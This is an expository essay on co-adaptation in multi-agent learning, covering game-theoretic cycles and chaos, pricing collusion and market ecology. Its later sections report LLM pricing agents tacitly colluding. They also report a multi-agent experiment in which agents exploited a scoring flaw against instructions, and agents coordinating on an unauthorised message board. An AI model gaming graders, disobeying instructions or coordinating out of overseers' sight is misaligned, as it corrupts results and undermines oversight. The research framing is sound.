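### A game that turns learners in circles

A simple game shows how cycles can arise. One player chooses a number x and receives xy, while the other chooses y and receives −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by changing its own number.

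Suppose both players follow the gradient, which means that each moves its number in the direction that would raise its payoff if the other stood still. With step size η, and both moving at once, the updates are

x ← x + ηy

y ← y − ηx

The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the two cross terms cancel. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1.01. After 100 steps it has grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70, so the distance itself has grown about 1.64-fold. The players spiral outwards, with one lap every 63 steps or so, although each step would have improved the player's payoff had the other not moved.

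Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. With η = 0.01, the players need 1,000 steps to travel as far, and their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 5%. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that simultaneous steps diverge at every step size in a wider class of such games.

If the players instead take turns, so that the second reacts to the first one's new number, the quantity x² + ηxy + y² stays constant. With η = 0.1, the players move around a closed loop, and their distance from the equilibrium varies by only about 5%. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that alternating players never reach the equilibrium, but that the average of their positions does. When the players move simultaneously, the average diverges too.

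*Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) lists the alternating case as a "limit cycle". Strictly, a limit cycle attracts nearby paths, but here every starting point has its own loop, so a disturbance would move the players to a different loop, where they would stay. This difference determines whether a population returns to its old cycle after an entrant has left.

Another small change makes the players converge. In the extragradient method, each player works out where an ordinary step would take them both, then steps from the original position using the gradient at that new point. *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) proves a convergence rate for the method, and with η = 0.1 the distance here shrinks to about 61% of its starting value after 100 steps. Changing the game can also make the players converge. If one player has a penalty of 0.05x² and the other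 a penalty of 0.05y², ordinary simultaneous steps of size 0.1 follow exactly the path that extragradient follows without the penalties. A designer therefore can't tell from the game or the learning rule alone whether play will be unstable.

In this example x and y can be any numbers, but probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Learners that spiral outwards in an ordinary game therefore end up near the edge of that range, where they play one action almost all the time and then switch to another.

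Cycling is common in zero-sum games. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that when players use follow-the-regularized-leader methods, in the limit of very small steps, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different methods from this family, and it extends to networks of agents that play zero-sum games with their neighbours.

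### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Cycles are at least regular, but Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that a small change to rock-paper-scissors can remove this regularity. In their version, one player receives ε for a tie and the other receives −ε. The game is still zero-sum, and the equilibrium is still to choose at random.

Sato and colleagues model reinforcement learning in rock-paper-scissors with a two-player form of replicator dynamics. When ε = 0, all paths are regular. When ε is 0.25 or 0.5, some starting points lead to chaos and others don't, and the two kinds are finely mixed. In one series with ε = 0.5, the first player began by choosing rock half the time. Learning was chaotic if that player initially chose paper 4% of the time and regular if it chose paper 5% of the time.

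Every path, chaotic or not, had the same average payoff as the equilibrium. Payoffs on individual steps varied more along these paths, so a risk-averse agent would prefer the equilibrium.

Sato and colleagues also tried tie payoffs that didn't sum to zero. When the sum was negative, each player stayed near one action, then moved to the next, always in the order rock, paper, scissors, and each stay lasted longer than the one before. When the sum was positive, the order was the same but the stays became irregular in length. In a training record, the lengthening stays would look like a population gradually settling down.

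These learners never forget, but *Coupled Replicator Equations* adds gradual memory loss and finds a wider range of behaviour, including limit cycles and chaos that comes in bursts.

### How common is chaos?

Rock-paper-scissors could be a special case. Galla and Farmer tested this by drawing games at random, with two players and 50 moves each. Each player keeps a score Q for every move, updated by

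Q_i ← (1 − α) Q_i + (expected payoff of move i)

and chooses move i with a probability proportional to exp(βQ_i). Here α is the rate of forgetting and β sets how strongly the player favours moves with high scores. The games also differ in Γ, the correlation between the two players' payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game and 0 when the payoffs are unrelated.

The strategies mostly settled when the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short, and mostly failed to settle when the payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. The most complicated motion appeared between zero-sum and unrelated payoffs, at a correlation of about −0.6, and Galla and Farmer say they don't understand why. A move could be popular for a while and then almost vanish, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². The players' combined payoff also fluctuated in bursts separated by quiet periods, so chaos can show in the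 reward record when a game isn't zero-sum.

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended the model to more players. As players are added, the range of settings in which learning leads to a single resting point shrinks, apparently towards zero. If the players compete, learning becomes chaotic instead. If their payoffs are positively correlated, the game has many resting points and the one they reach depends on where they start, so a designer can't tell from the rules alone where the population will settle.

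The result for large numbers of players comes from a calculation for games with infinitely many moves. Simulating games with many players directly is impractical because a game with 10 players and 10 moves each needs 100 billion random payoffs. Sanders and colleagues checked the calculation against much smaller games and judged it reasonably accurate.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) also studies random games with many players. It proves that a simple adaptive rule reaches a pure equilibrium, where no player randomises, in all but an exponentially small fraction of the large games that have one. This is compatible with the result above, despite seeming to contradict it, because the two concern different learning rules and this one leaves out games without a pure equilibrium. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable with any algorithm, but they simulated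 only one family of rules, and the xy game shows how much changing the rule can matter.

### The impossibility theorem

Milionis and colleagues asked whether any learning rule could reach equilibrium in every game. They considered continuous, deterministic and memoryless rules, under which the players' current strategies fully determine their next ones. They proved that no such rule converges to exactly the set of Nash equilibria in a two-player variant of rock-paper-scissors.

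The equilibria of this game form a six-sided loop around a hole, inside a four-dimensional strategy space that has no holes. A smooth flow cannot draw every starting point into the loop and keep it close, because that would in effect turn a solid into a ring without tearing it. Some strategies that are not equilibria must therefore stay fixed, cycle or otherwise persist.

The theorem that in some games no dynamics converge to a Nash equilibrium holds only under a strict definition of convergence, which requires the dynamics to stay at any equilibrium they start from and treats connected equilibria alike. Without these requirements, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, a trivial rule works in every game: choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it. The game used in the proof is also degenerate, which means that its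 payoffs coincide in a way that almost no game's payoffs do. However, Milionis and colleagues also proved a version for approximate equilibria that covers a range of nondegenerate games, for approximations of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

The trivial rule requires players to know an equilibrium before they start learning, and computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can find one in every game. Biggar and colleagues therefore conjecture that any rule that always converges must include at least one step that is too hard to compute. They prove this, under standard assumptions, for two families of rules and for any rule whose progress can be tracked by an easily computed score. The general conjecture remains open, and they show that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

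### Where convergence is proved

Some kinds of game have convergence guarantees. In two-player zero-sum games, average play converges under fictitious play, in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour. The players' current strategies also converge under several newer methods, including extragradient.

Potential games are more relevant to niches. In these games, when one agent alone changes its behaviour, a function shared by all agents changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. The two-patch foraging example is a potential game. Its shared function is the sum, over both patches, of V/1 + V/2 + … + V/n, where V is the patch's yield and n is the number of foragers there.

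| Foragers on A (yield 12) | Foragers on B (yield 5) | Shared function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 22 |
| 2 | 1 | 23 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.5 |
| 0 | 3 | about 9.2 |

When one of three foragers leaves A for B, its take rises from 4 to 5, and the function also rises by 1. If foragers move one at a time, and only when they gain, every move raises the function, so they must eventually stop. Here they stop with two on A and one on B. If all three moved at once, they could overshoot the function's maximum, which is why they alternated between the patches in the earlier example.

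In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for potential games with changing states. Agents that each follow the gradient of their own return converge to a Nash equilibrium without coordinating. This guarantee comes closest to multi-agent reinforcement learning as people practise it. But they also show that a game can be a potential game in every state and still not be one overall. If foragers wear their patches down, so that today's choices change tomorrow's yields, the guarantee may no longer apply.

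### What carries over to deep networks

Most of these results assume that a player can adjust each probability separately and knows what every action would have earned. A deep network instead learns from the actions it tried. One update also changes its behaviour in many situations, because the same weights control its behaviour in all of them. Common training methods add randomness, and many keep a memory of past updates, so the impossibility theorem doesn't cover them. Milionis and colleagues note that randomised learning rules can converge to approximate equilibria.

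The maps of where random games settle don't transfer directly either, because an algorithm such as PPO has no single setting that corresponds to α or β. Random payoffs also differ from those in most environments, where similar strategies, such as two slightly different ways of foraging, usually earn similar amounts.

The convergence proofs are no safer to rely on. An environment designer can rarely show that a game with thousands of states has a potential function, and a proof for exact gradients does not cover a large network trained on samples. The proofs are still useful for recognizing environments where co-adaptation may not settle. Settling is less likely when agents have opposed interests or long memories, or when many of them compete, so a designer whose environment has these features should spend more effort on saved copies and long runs.

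### Forecasting the path, the order or the statistics

A population that doesn't settle can still be partly predictable. A forecast can cover the exact path (which policies the agents will have at a given time), the order (which behaviour will follow which, without dates), or the statistics (how often something will happen, across runs or over a long period).

Chaos severely limits how far ahead the path can be forecast. The largest growth rate that Sato and colleagues list is 0.0616 per unit of time. At that rate, a small difference grows tenfold about every 37 units. An observer who knows the starting probabilities to one part in a million would be off by 0.1 after roughly 190 units. Measuring them a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 110 units.

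Prediction is even harder for someone who sees only the players' behaviour and doesn't know the equations. Sato and colleagues estimate that such an observer needs an enormous amount of data to extrapolate motion with more than about five dimensions. The random games with 50 moves have 98 dimensions, although the motion often occupies fewer.

Sato and colleagues argue that when one player's learning is regular, an opponent with even a crude ability to extrapolate can earn more reward. By the definition used here, that would be a niche for a forecaster. They also conjecture, though nobody has proved, that sufficiently sophisticated learners would end either at an equilibrium or in chaos, because no opponent could gain by forecasting them in either case.

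The order of behaviours can remain predictable even when their exact path is not. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where players stay with each move for irregular lengths of time, an observer can't forecast when a player will leave rock, but can be confident that paper comes next. Knowing the order may be enough for a designer who has to prepare for the next niche.

### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that games people enjoy, such as Go and StarCraft, share the shape of a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's overall strength, and width represents the number of strategies at that strength that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again among the strongest strategies. If this is right, we can roughly predict how learning will go in these games. Learners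 should cycle mostly at middling strength and make steadier progress later.

The account includes a theorem about the middle. If each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves before either a win or a loss becomes impossible, the game contains a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down). The proof constructs strategies that each encode a number in their opening moves. Each strategy then looks up both players' numbers in a table and plays to win, draw or lose as the table specifies. The table can be filled in to produce any cycle among these strategies. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, enough for a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

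No sensible player would use these strategies, and the theorem doesn't show that cycles become rarer near the top. Czarnecki and colleagues based that claim on samples of players from nine real games. Most samples had about 1,000 players, largely search programs of varying depth, including some that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium mixture of each sample, set aside the players in it as the strongest group, and repeated the process on the rest. The groups of middling strength were the largest.

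They then simulated training in these sampled games. Each population began with the weakest strategies. At each step, the program replaced the oldest member with a new strategy that beat the population on average, always choosing the weakest such strategy to make the test hard. Small populations cycled. Populations above a critical size, which differed between games, reached the best strategy in almost every experiment. The exception was the Disc game, an artificial game made of cycles, where populations of every size failed.

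When training goes in circles, a designer can therefore try enlarging the set of opponents. But Czarnecki and colleagues know of no simple way to calculate the critical size in advance. The sampling may also have contributed to the shape, since programs that search deeply are likely to choose similar moves. The account covers only two-player zero-sum games, and there are exceptions even among these. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, the groups kept growing towards the top.

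KataGo beats human amateurs, who beat the entrants that beat KataGo, and this cycle doesn't fit the spinning-top account well. However, the account allows some cycles at every skill level, and KataGo may be further from optimal play than we would infer from its record against people.

### Convergence in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually large set of independent runs of Core War, a 1984 programming game. In the game, short programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. Because a program can overwrite any part of that memory, including its own code, small edits can reverse the result of a battle.

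In each round, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) proposed and edited programs, and an evolutionary algorithm sorted them into many kinds and kept the best of each. The round's champion was the program that did best against the champions of earlier rounds. This is evolution guided by a language model, not reinforcement learning. It also isn't full co-adaptation, because the earlier champions never changed.

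Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs, each from a different human-written program. They tested the champions against 317 other human-written programs and recorded each champion's results as a list of scores. Over the rounds, champions beat or tied more of these unfamiliar opponents, and the lists from different runs grew more alike. The champions' source code stayed as varied as before, as measured by a numerical summary of the text.

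Someone who had watched many of these runs could therefore predict something about how a later champion would perform, but very little about what its code would look like. Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict a program's success from its code alone. A simple statistical model explained about 46% of the variation in success between programs, a moderate result for a method that simulates no battles.

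The convergence is weaker than the headline claim implies. It doesn't appear in every run and is visible only in the pooled data, and complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds according to the fitted curve. Some of the convergence may also result from how the researchers measured it, because two programs that beat nearly every opponent must have similar lists of results, even if they win in different ways.

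Within each run, behaviour also changed more slowly over the rounds. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this, because each new champion is a smaller fraction of a growing set of opponents. The same design suppresses cycles, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. They found 77% fewer of these trios when programs trained against up to ten previous champions than when they trained against only the latest. Training against many old opponents therefore seems to prevent repetition, but it may also slow the appearance of new behaviour.

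### How many runs a forecast needs

Other populations are of little use for predicting the exact path of one population unless they all settle in the same place. The experimenter needs copies of that population. Restarting a few pairs of nearly identical copies, each pair taken from a different point in training, shows how quickly a forecast goes wrong.

Testing a forecast of the order in which behaviours appear requires new runs from randomly initialised networks. If the same order appears in all n runs, the 95% lower confidence limit on how often it occurs is 0.05^(1/n), which is only 5% for a single run. Showing that the order isn't random takes fewer runs than showing that it occurs most of the time. If five behaviours were equally likely to appear in any order, two runs would match by chance 1 time in 120. A match is weaker evidence when some behaviours can't appear before others, as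 ramp defence can't appear before ramp use.

| Forecast | What to run | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exact path | A few pairs of restarts from the same population | How far ahead a forecast of that population holds |
| Order | 14 independent runs with no exception | The order occurs in at least 80% of runs |
| Order | 29 independent runs with no exception | At least 90% |
| Order | 59 independent runs with no exception | At least 95% |
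| Statistics | 24 independent runs | The share of runs with some outcome, to within about 20 percentage points |
| Statistics | 96 independent runs | The same share, to within about 10 points |

The last two rows assume a share near one half, where the uncertainty is greatest. Claims about variety between runs also need many runs. For a single normally distributed measure, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 47% with 10 runs and about 15% with 96. With 10 runs, Kumar and colleagues would probably have missed a trend as weak as the one they found.

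One long run can sometimes replace many short ones. In their random games, Sanders and colleagues never saw more than one cycle or chaotic pattern in the same game, so a sufficiently long run should show how often each behaviour occurs there. If a game has several resting points, each run settles at one, and extending it reveals nothing about the others. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, the starting point affects the motion however long the run lasts. An experimenter who doesn't know which case applies should begin with several runs of moderate length, and extend a few only if all of them seem to show the same range of behaviour.

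## Looking for niches among deployed agents and in markets

An experimenter can freeze the residents of a simulator, reset their world and rerun its history, but cannot do this with petrol stations or a stock market. Firms also rarely disclose how their software works. The right question is still how much of a newcomer's gain comes from what the residents have learned, as in the two-by-two design, but researchers have to answer it with weaker comparisons.

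### Substitutes for the laboratory controls

Firms usually adopt new software at different times, so those that haven't yet adopted it can serve as a comparison group. Suppose adopters' margins rise from 8 to 11 cents a litre while other firms' margins rise from 8 to 9. The estimated effect is (11 − 8) − (9 − 8) = 2 cents. This is correct only if adopters' margins would also have risen by 1 cent without the software.

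Co-adaptation causes a further problem because neighbouring firms respond to an adopter's prices. If the other firms' extra cent is a response to the adopters' higher prices, the true effect on adopters is 3 cents. Researchers therefore need to compare separate markets, as well as comparing adopters with nearby rivals.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered adoption | How outcomes changed after adoption, compared with similar markets | Whether adopters were already heading for a different outcome |
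| Natural experiment, where an outside event changes who adopts | The effect on those whom the event led to adopt | Why adoption had that effect |
| Logs | Who did what, in what order, and after seeing what | What would have happened otherwise |
| Simulation fitted to data | What the simulated agents do when frozen, reset or replaced | Whether the real agents would do the same |

Pricing software is the best-studied case, with evidence from both simulations and a real market.

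### Two sellers that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products. In each period, both sellers choose one of 15 prices at the same time, knowing only the two prices from the period before. Each seller uses Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a table of estimated values. After charging price a in situation s and earning profit π, it updates one entry:

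Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the prices a′ the seller could charge next, α is the learning rate, and δ is the weight on future profits. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each table has 3,375 entries. The sellers choose prices at random at first, then less and less often.

The researchers scored the outcome by the profit gain

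Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is now the average profit per seller after learning, π_N is the profit at the competitive equilibrium, and π_M is the profit if the two sellers priced like a monopoly. A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and the average gain was between 70% and 90%. Nobody had told the algorithms to collude, and they couldn't communicate except through their prices.

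Economists reserve "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding one another for keeping to them and punishing price cuts. High prices could also mean that the sellers had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues tested for collusion by taking control of one trained seller for a single period and making it undercut the other. The other seller cut its price in response, and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that undercut lost more than it gained.

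Sellers without memory, which cannot punish other sellers, earned little more than the competitive profit, as did sellers that gave little weight to the future. With δ = 0.35, the gain was 16%, and rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price would alone produce a gain of about 12%. Bad learning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the increase.

Adding sellers reduced the gain but didn't remove it. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

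### Would real sellers learn this?

At typical settings, the sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle. If prices changed every five minutes, that would take about eight years. Their profits started to rise much earlier, but *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) still describes Q-learning as too slow to learn in a live market. A firm would have to train the algorithm beforehand in a simulation.

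What sellers learn in training may not transfer to new partners or markets. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners, the gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The new pairs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes work in which collusion broke down when sellers used policies from their training environment in the market. It also cites a study where Q-learners that explored enough did not collude, and it finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning for pricing.

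A deeper dispute concerns why the prices rise. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) summarises work by Asker and colleagues, who blame asynchronous updating, where a seller revises its estimate only for the price it has just charged. Its estimates for other prices may date from a time when its rival behaved differently. With synchronous updating, the seller also works out what every other price would have earned, and collusion disappears. But a seller can do this only if it knows or can estimate how customers would have responded, which may be difficult in practice.

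Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the two sides had studied different kinds of exploration. They maintain that asynchronous sellers do learn genuine collusion when exploration is random.

More recent work weakens the objection about speed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster in the same simplified market, though only in some runs. The paper also argues that an algorithm can't learn to collude while its rival is still pricing at random, because a random rival doesn't punish undercutting. A designer who monitors only this exploratory phase would therefore miss any collusion that develops later.

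Prices can also stay high when sellers don't punish rivals for price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes Q-learners that settle on such prices, and points out that tests for retaliation would miss them. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against treating every price above the competitive level as collusion. An existing seller may be able to profit straight away from a price cut if rivals don't punish it, but if they do, the high price only looks like a niche.

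Taken together, these studies show that some learners can collude under some conditions. They don't tell us how often deployed systems do.

### What a high price leaves for a newcomer

Once trained, the sellers could gain very little by changing their strategies. In the closely examined experiment, a best response to the rival would have raised a seller's payoff by an average of 0.2%. Calvano and colleagues leave open whether a seller could exploit a rival that is still learning, as a strategic player can exploit some no-regret learners. As in the two-patch example, a market where neither seller can improve may still have room for a third.

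The size of that opening follows from the demand formula in their baseline. A product that costs 1 to supply and sells at price p_i gets the share

exp((2 − p_i) / 0.25) / [1 + Σ_j exp((2 − p_j) / 0.25)]

of potential customers, where the sum covers all the products on sale and the 1 represents buying nothing. The two-seller competitive price is about 1.47, and one of the commonest prices that the trained sellers reached was 1.78. Suppose that a third seller arrives with a product that is just as good and just as cheap to supply.

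| How the two residents price | Newcomer's price | Newcomer's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| They stay at the competitive price, 1.47 | 1.40 | 0.155 |
| They stay at the learned price, 1.78 | 1.53 | 0.281 |
| All three move to the three-seller competitive price | 1.37 | 0.120 |
| All three learn to collude, with the average gain of 64% | varies | about 0.20 |

Suppose that being in the market costs the newcomer 0.18 per period, and that the reference policy is to stay out. The gain G from entering is then −0.025 against residents that price competitively and +0.101 against residents that have learned to charge 1.78, so the learned high price makes entry profitable.

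It's less clear that this is an emergent niche in the strict sense. Untrained sellers pick prices at random, and these are also above the competitive level on average, so entry might have been profitable before any seller learned. The comparison with competitive residents is more relevant to a regulator, but testing whether learning created the niche requires the comparison with untrained residents.

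The opening may not last. The newcomer in the second row cuts each resident's profit from 0.323 to 0.152. The trained policies respond only to the two residents' own prices, so if the owners froze them, the residents would keep charging 1.78 and the newcomer would keep its customers. If the residents keep learning, they may start a price war, in which case the newcomer would lose 0.06 per period after its costs. If all three eventually learn to collude as well as trios did in the simulations, the newcomer would make about 0.02. A firm deciding whether to enter therefore has to forecast how the residents will learn, because a test against frozen policies would give it the most favorable of these results.

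Calvano and colleagues also ran simulations where one firm entered and left at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. This disrupted collusion more than any other change they tried. The average gain fell below 60%, and many price cuts became profitable. But that firm had learned alongside the others from the start, so it wasn't an entrant as defined here. For a direct test, one could train two sellers until they settle, add a third that has never trained with them, and compare the results when the residents keep learning and when they don't.

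### German petrol stations

Germany has required petrol stations to report price changes in real time since 2013, and pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used prices from every station in the country between January 2016 and December 2018 to study how the software affected margins.

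They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in three measures: how often a station changed its price in a day, the average size of the changes, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these measures fell within the same four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the changes fell in the middle of 2017.

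Stations choose whether to adopt the software, so comparing adopters with non-adopters could confuse its effect with that of, for example, a good manager. Assad and colleagues therefore used as an instrument the share of each brand's stations that had adopted, a variable that should affect margins only by changing who adopts. If most of a brand's stations adopt, headquarters probably helped pay for the software, and that decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station. The approach would fail if brands that promoted the software changed something else about their pricing at the same time.

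Margins rose by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%, after adoption. Stations with no competitor in their postcode had no measurable gain in margin, and their highest prices fell. Where two stations shared a market and both adopted, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents, or about 38%, compared with markets where neither did. Where only one adopted, the average margin didn't change.

This pattern is hard to explain by better demand forecasting, since a monopolist should benefit from that too. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay show mathematically that faster pricing technology can raise prices without collusion, even if only one firm has it. The German results show no sign of an increase with a single adopter. But their model also allows high prices without conventional collusion when every firm automates, so the results from markets where both stations adopted don't show whether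 the stations colluded.

Assad and colleagues took two further findings as signs that the algorithms had learned to collude. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted them. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

Neither the delay nor the increase in immediate matching is decisive. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* notes that researchers have found a similar time scale for human collusion, so the delay could also reflect managers learning to use the software. Assad and colleagues identified adopters partly by their fast reactions, so some increase in immediate matching would follow from the method itself. The difference between price cuts and rises is more informative, because the selection rule doesn't obviously produce it.

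The estimated effect has changed between versions. The earlier working paper listed under Assad gave a smaller figure for markets with two adopters. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarised a revision that used four signs of adoption and classified about 20% of stations as adopters. A webinar notice from MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave yet another figure.

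| Version | Average rise in margin after adoption | Rise where every station adopts |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| January 2021 | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Clark and Ershov, 2023 | about 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |
| MSI, 2024 | not given | 30% (two or three stations) |

The effect has the same direction in every version. The abstract of the journal version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), also reports that margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if all of them adopted algorithmic pricing. "Roughly 30 to 40%" fairly describes that effect, and 38% alone would be too precise.

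If a lone adopter gains nothing, the software faces an invasion barrier among independent stations. A brand can overcome this barrier by introducing the software at many stations at once. However, the average margin could also stay unchanged if the adopter gained and its neighbour lost the same amount, so checking whether a lone adopter gains would require each station's margin.

### Sellers built on language models

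Language-model agents can set prices without the long training that Q-learning needs. Their weights normally stay fixed while they trade, and they adapt by reading the record of earlier prices, sales and plans. They may still adapt to one another, but pretraining affects their behavior much more than an initially empty Q-table affects a Q-learner's.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that LLM agents quickly and consistently reached prices above the competitive level in experiments. The researchers compared a prompt that emphasized long-run profit with one that added that a lower price can sell more units. Neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were substantially higher with the first, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. The agents given the first prompt already understood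 that lower prices sell more, so the difference probably came from how the prompt framed the task.

The result held with noisy demand, unequal firms, different pricing agents and newer models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) adds that giving competitors different language models does not reliably disrupt collusion, so a designer can't assume that a varied population will compete.

These agents also write down their plans, and analysis of the plans suggests that they keep prices high to avoid price wars. However, *Who Leads and Who Collects* cautions against taking agents' explanations at face value. Forcing a price cut, as in the Q-learning experiments, is a better test of whether they would retaliate.

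I expect a newcomer's prospects to depend on the same prompts. These experiments show how incumbents price, but they did not measure the profit of a third seller that arrives after the others have built up a history.

### Trading strategies as species

Financial markets offer a closer match to ecology, because a successful trader has more money to invest and so has a larger effect on prices. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2021) used this comparison in *How market ecology explains market malfunction*, where the wealth invested in a strategy corresponds to a species' abundance. Their model has three kinds of investor. Value investors buy assets that seem underpriced, trend followers buy assets whose prices have been rising, and noise traders trade partly at random.

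The model's main result is that a strategy's return depends strongly on how much wealth is invested in it and in the other two. This is the crowding effect from the two-patch example, with money in place of foragers. But near the balance of wealth at which the market is efficient, more wealth in any one strategy increases the returns of the other two. A trader who judged a strategy by its past returns alone would miss both effects, since those returns were earned under a different distribution of wealth.

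Wealth would slowly move towards the efficient balance if there were no randomness, but when returns are about as uncertain as in real markets, chance gains and losses keep moving it away, and the market spends long periods out of balance. Prices then fluctuate more than the value of the assets justifies and can stay far from that value. The changing mix of strategies can thus cause instability without any bad news from outside the market.

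Each investor in Scholl and colleagues' model keeps its own strategy, and only the money behind each strategy changes, so the model is closer to selection than to reinforcement learning. It is a toy model with three strategies, and it can't predict when a particular market will become unstable. It does give a good reason to record how much money follows each strategy, though this is difficult because funds keep their methods secret.

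### A flaw that spread through a shared library

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind that shows in more detail how an opportunity spreads. The figures here come from Jack Clark's account of the experiment in his newsletter, *Import AI 472*.

The researchers gave 71 mathematical problems, some of them unsolved, to 100 agents running the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a library that displayed every successful submission. Their instructions forbade cheating. After 57 minutes, with 37 problems correctly solved, one agent found a flaw in the automatic scoring that let it get credit without a valid proof. The library showed its submission to everyone, and in the next 27 minutes the group got credit for the remaining 34 problems, at about twice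 the earlier rate.

Nine agents used the flaw despite the instructions, and five more did so after hesitating. Twenty-four refused and objected, for instance by warning others or reporting the fault. The other 62 never noticed it. The 14 agents that used the flaw were fewer than two in five of the 38 that the researchers classed as either using or opposing it, but they were enough to exhaust the list of problems.

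Clark mentions no training during the run, so the agents' weights apparently stayed the same. The exploit spread through the library and then through messages, so the change was in the agents' shared records and in what each agent had read. Deleting the records and starting new agents should therefore remove the behaviour, which wouldn't work if training had written it into the weights.

The flaw was not an emergent niche, because the first agent to find it would have benefited even if the other 99 had been absent. But once some agents were cheating, honest work became less attractive relative to cheating. A solved problem disappeared from the list, so an agent working on a genuine proof could lose the credit to a cheating agent at any moment. Some of the agents that switched to cheating gave this as their reason.

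Whistleblowing doesn't qualify as a second niche, even though it had no purpose until somebody cheated, because no reward for the objectors is described. They couldn't remove false proofs, and nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints during the run.

The timing and the agents' notes are strong evidence that the library spread the exploit in this run. They don't establish how much more slowly it would have spread without the library, because several agents might have found the flaw independently. Unlike a market, this population can be rerun, so researchers could plant the same flaw in several groups, some with the library and some without, and compare how fast the exploit spreads.

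Logs from outside a laboratory are harder to interpret. Clark also describes how, in June 2026, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a public German wiki during a web-search task. The agents asked for answers and pooled their results. Activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI found out, which suggests that the company intervened. The posts show that the agents exchanged information, but without their scores nobody can calculate how much each agent gained.

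### Forecast risks and observed ones

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* summarises *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. Two of the survey's seven risk factors concern co-adaptation directly. "Destabilising dynamics" are dangerous feedback loops and unpredictability that arise when agents adapt to one another. "Selection pressures" favour undesirable behaviour through competition, repeated deployment of new versions or continued learning.

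According to the summary, agents were already being used for tasks such as trading valuable assets and recommending actions to military commanders, but most of the dynamics it lists had not yet emerged. The risk factors were therefore mainly a classification of what could go wrong.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* treats this as an example of the survey's warnings coming true. Agents influenced one another in both this incident and the mathematics experiment, but the two cases are weaker evidence of selection, which would require some versions or behaviours to become more common because they did better than others.

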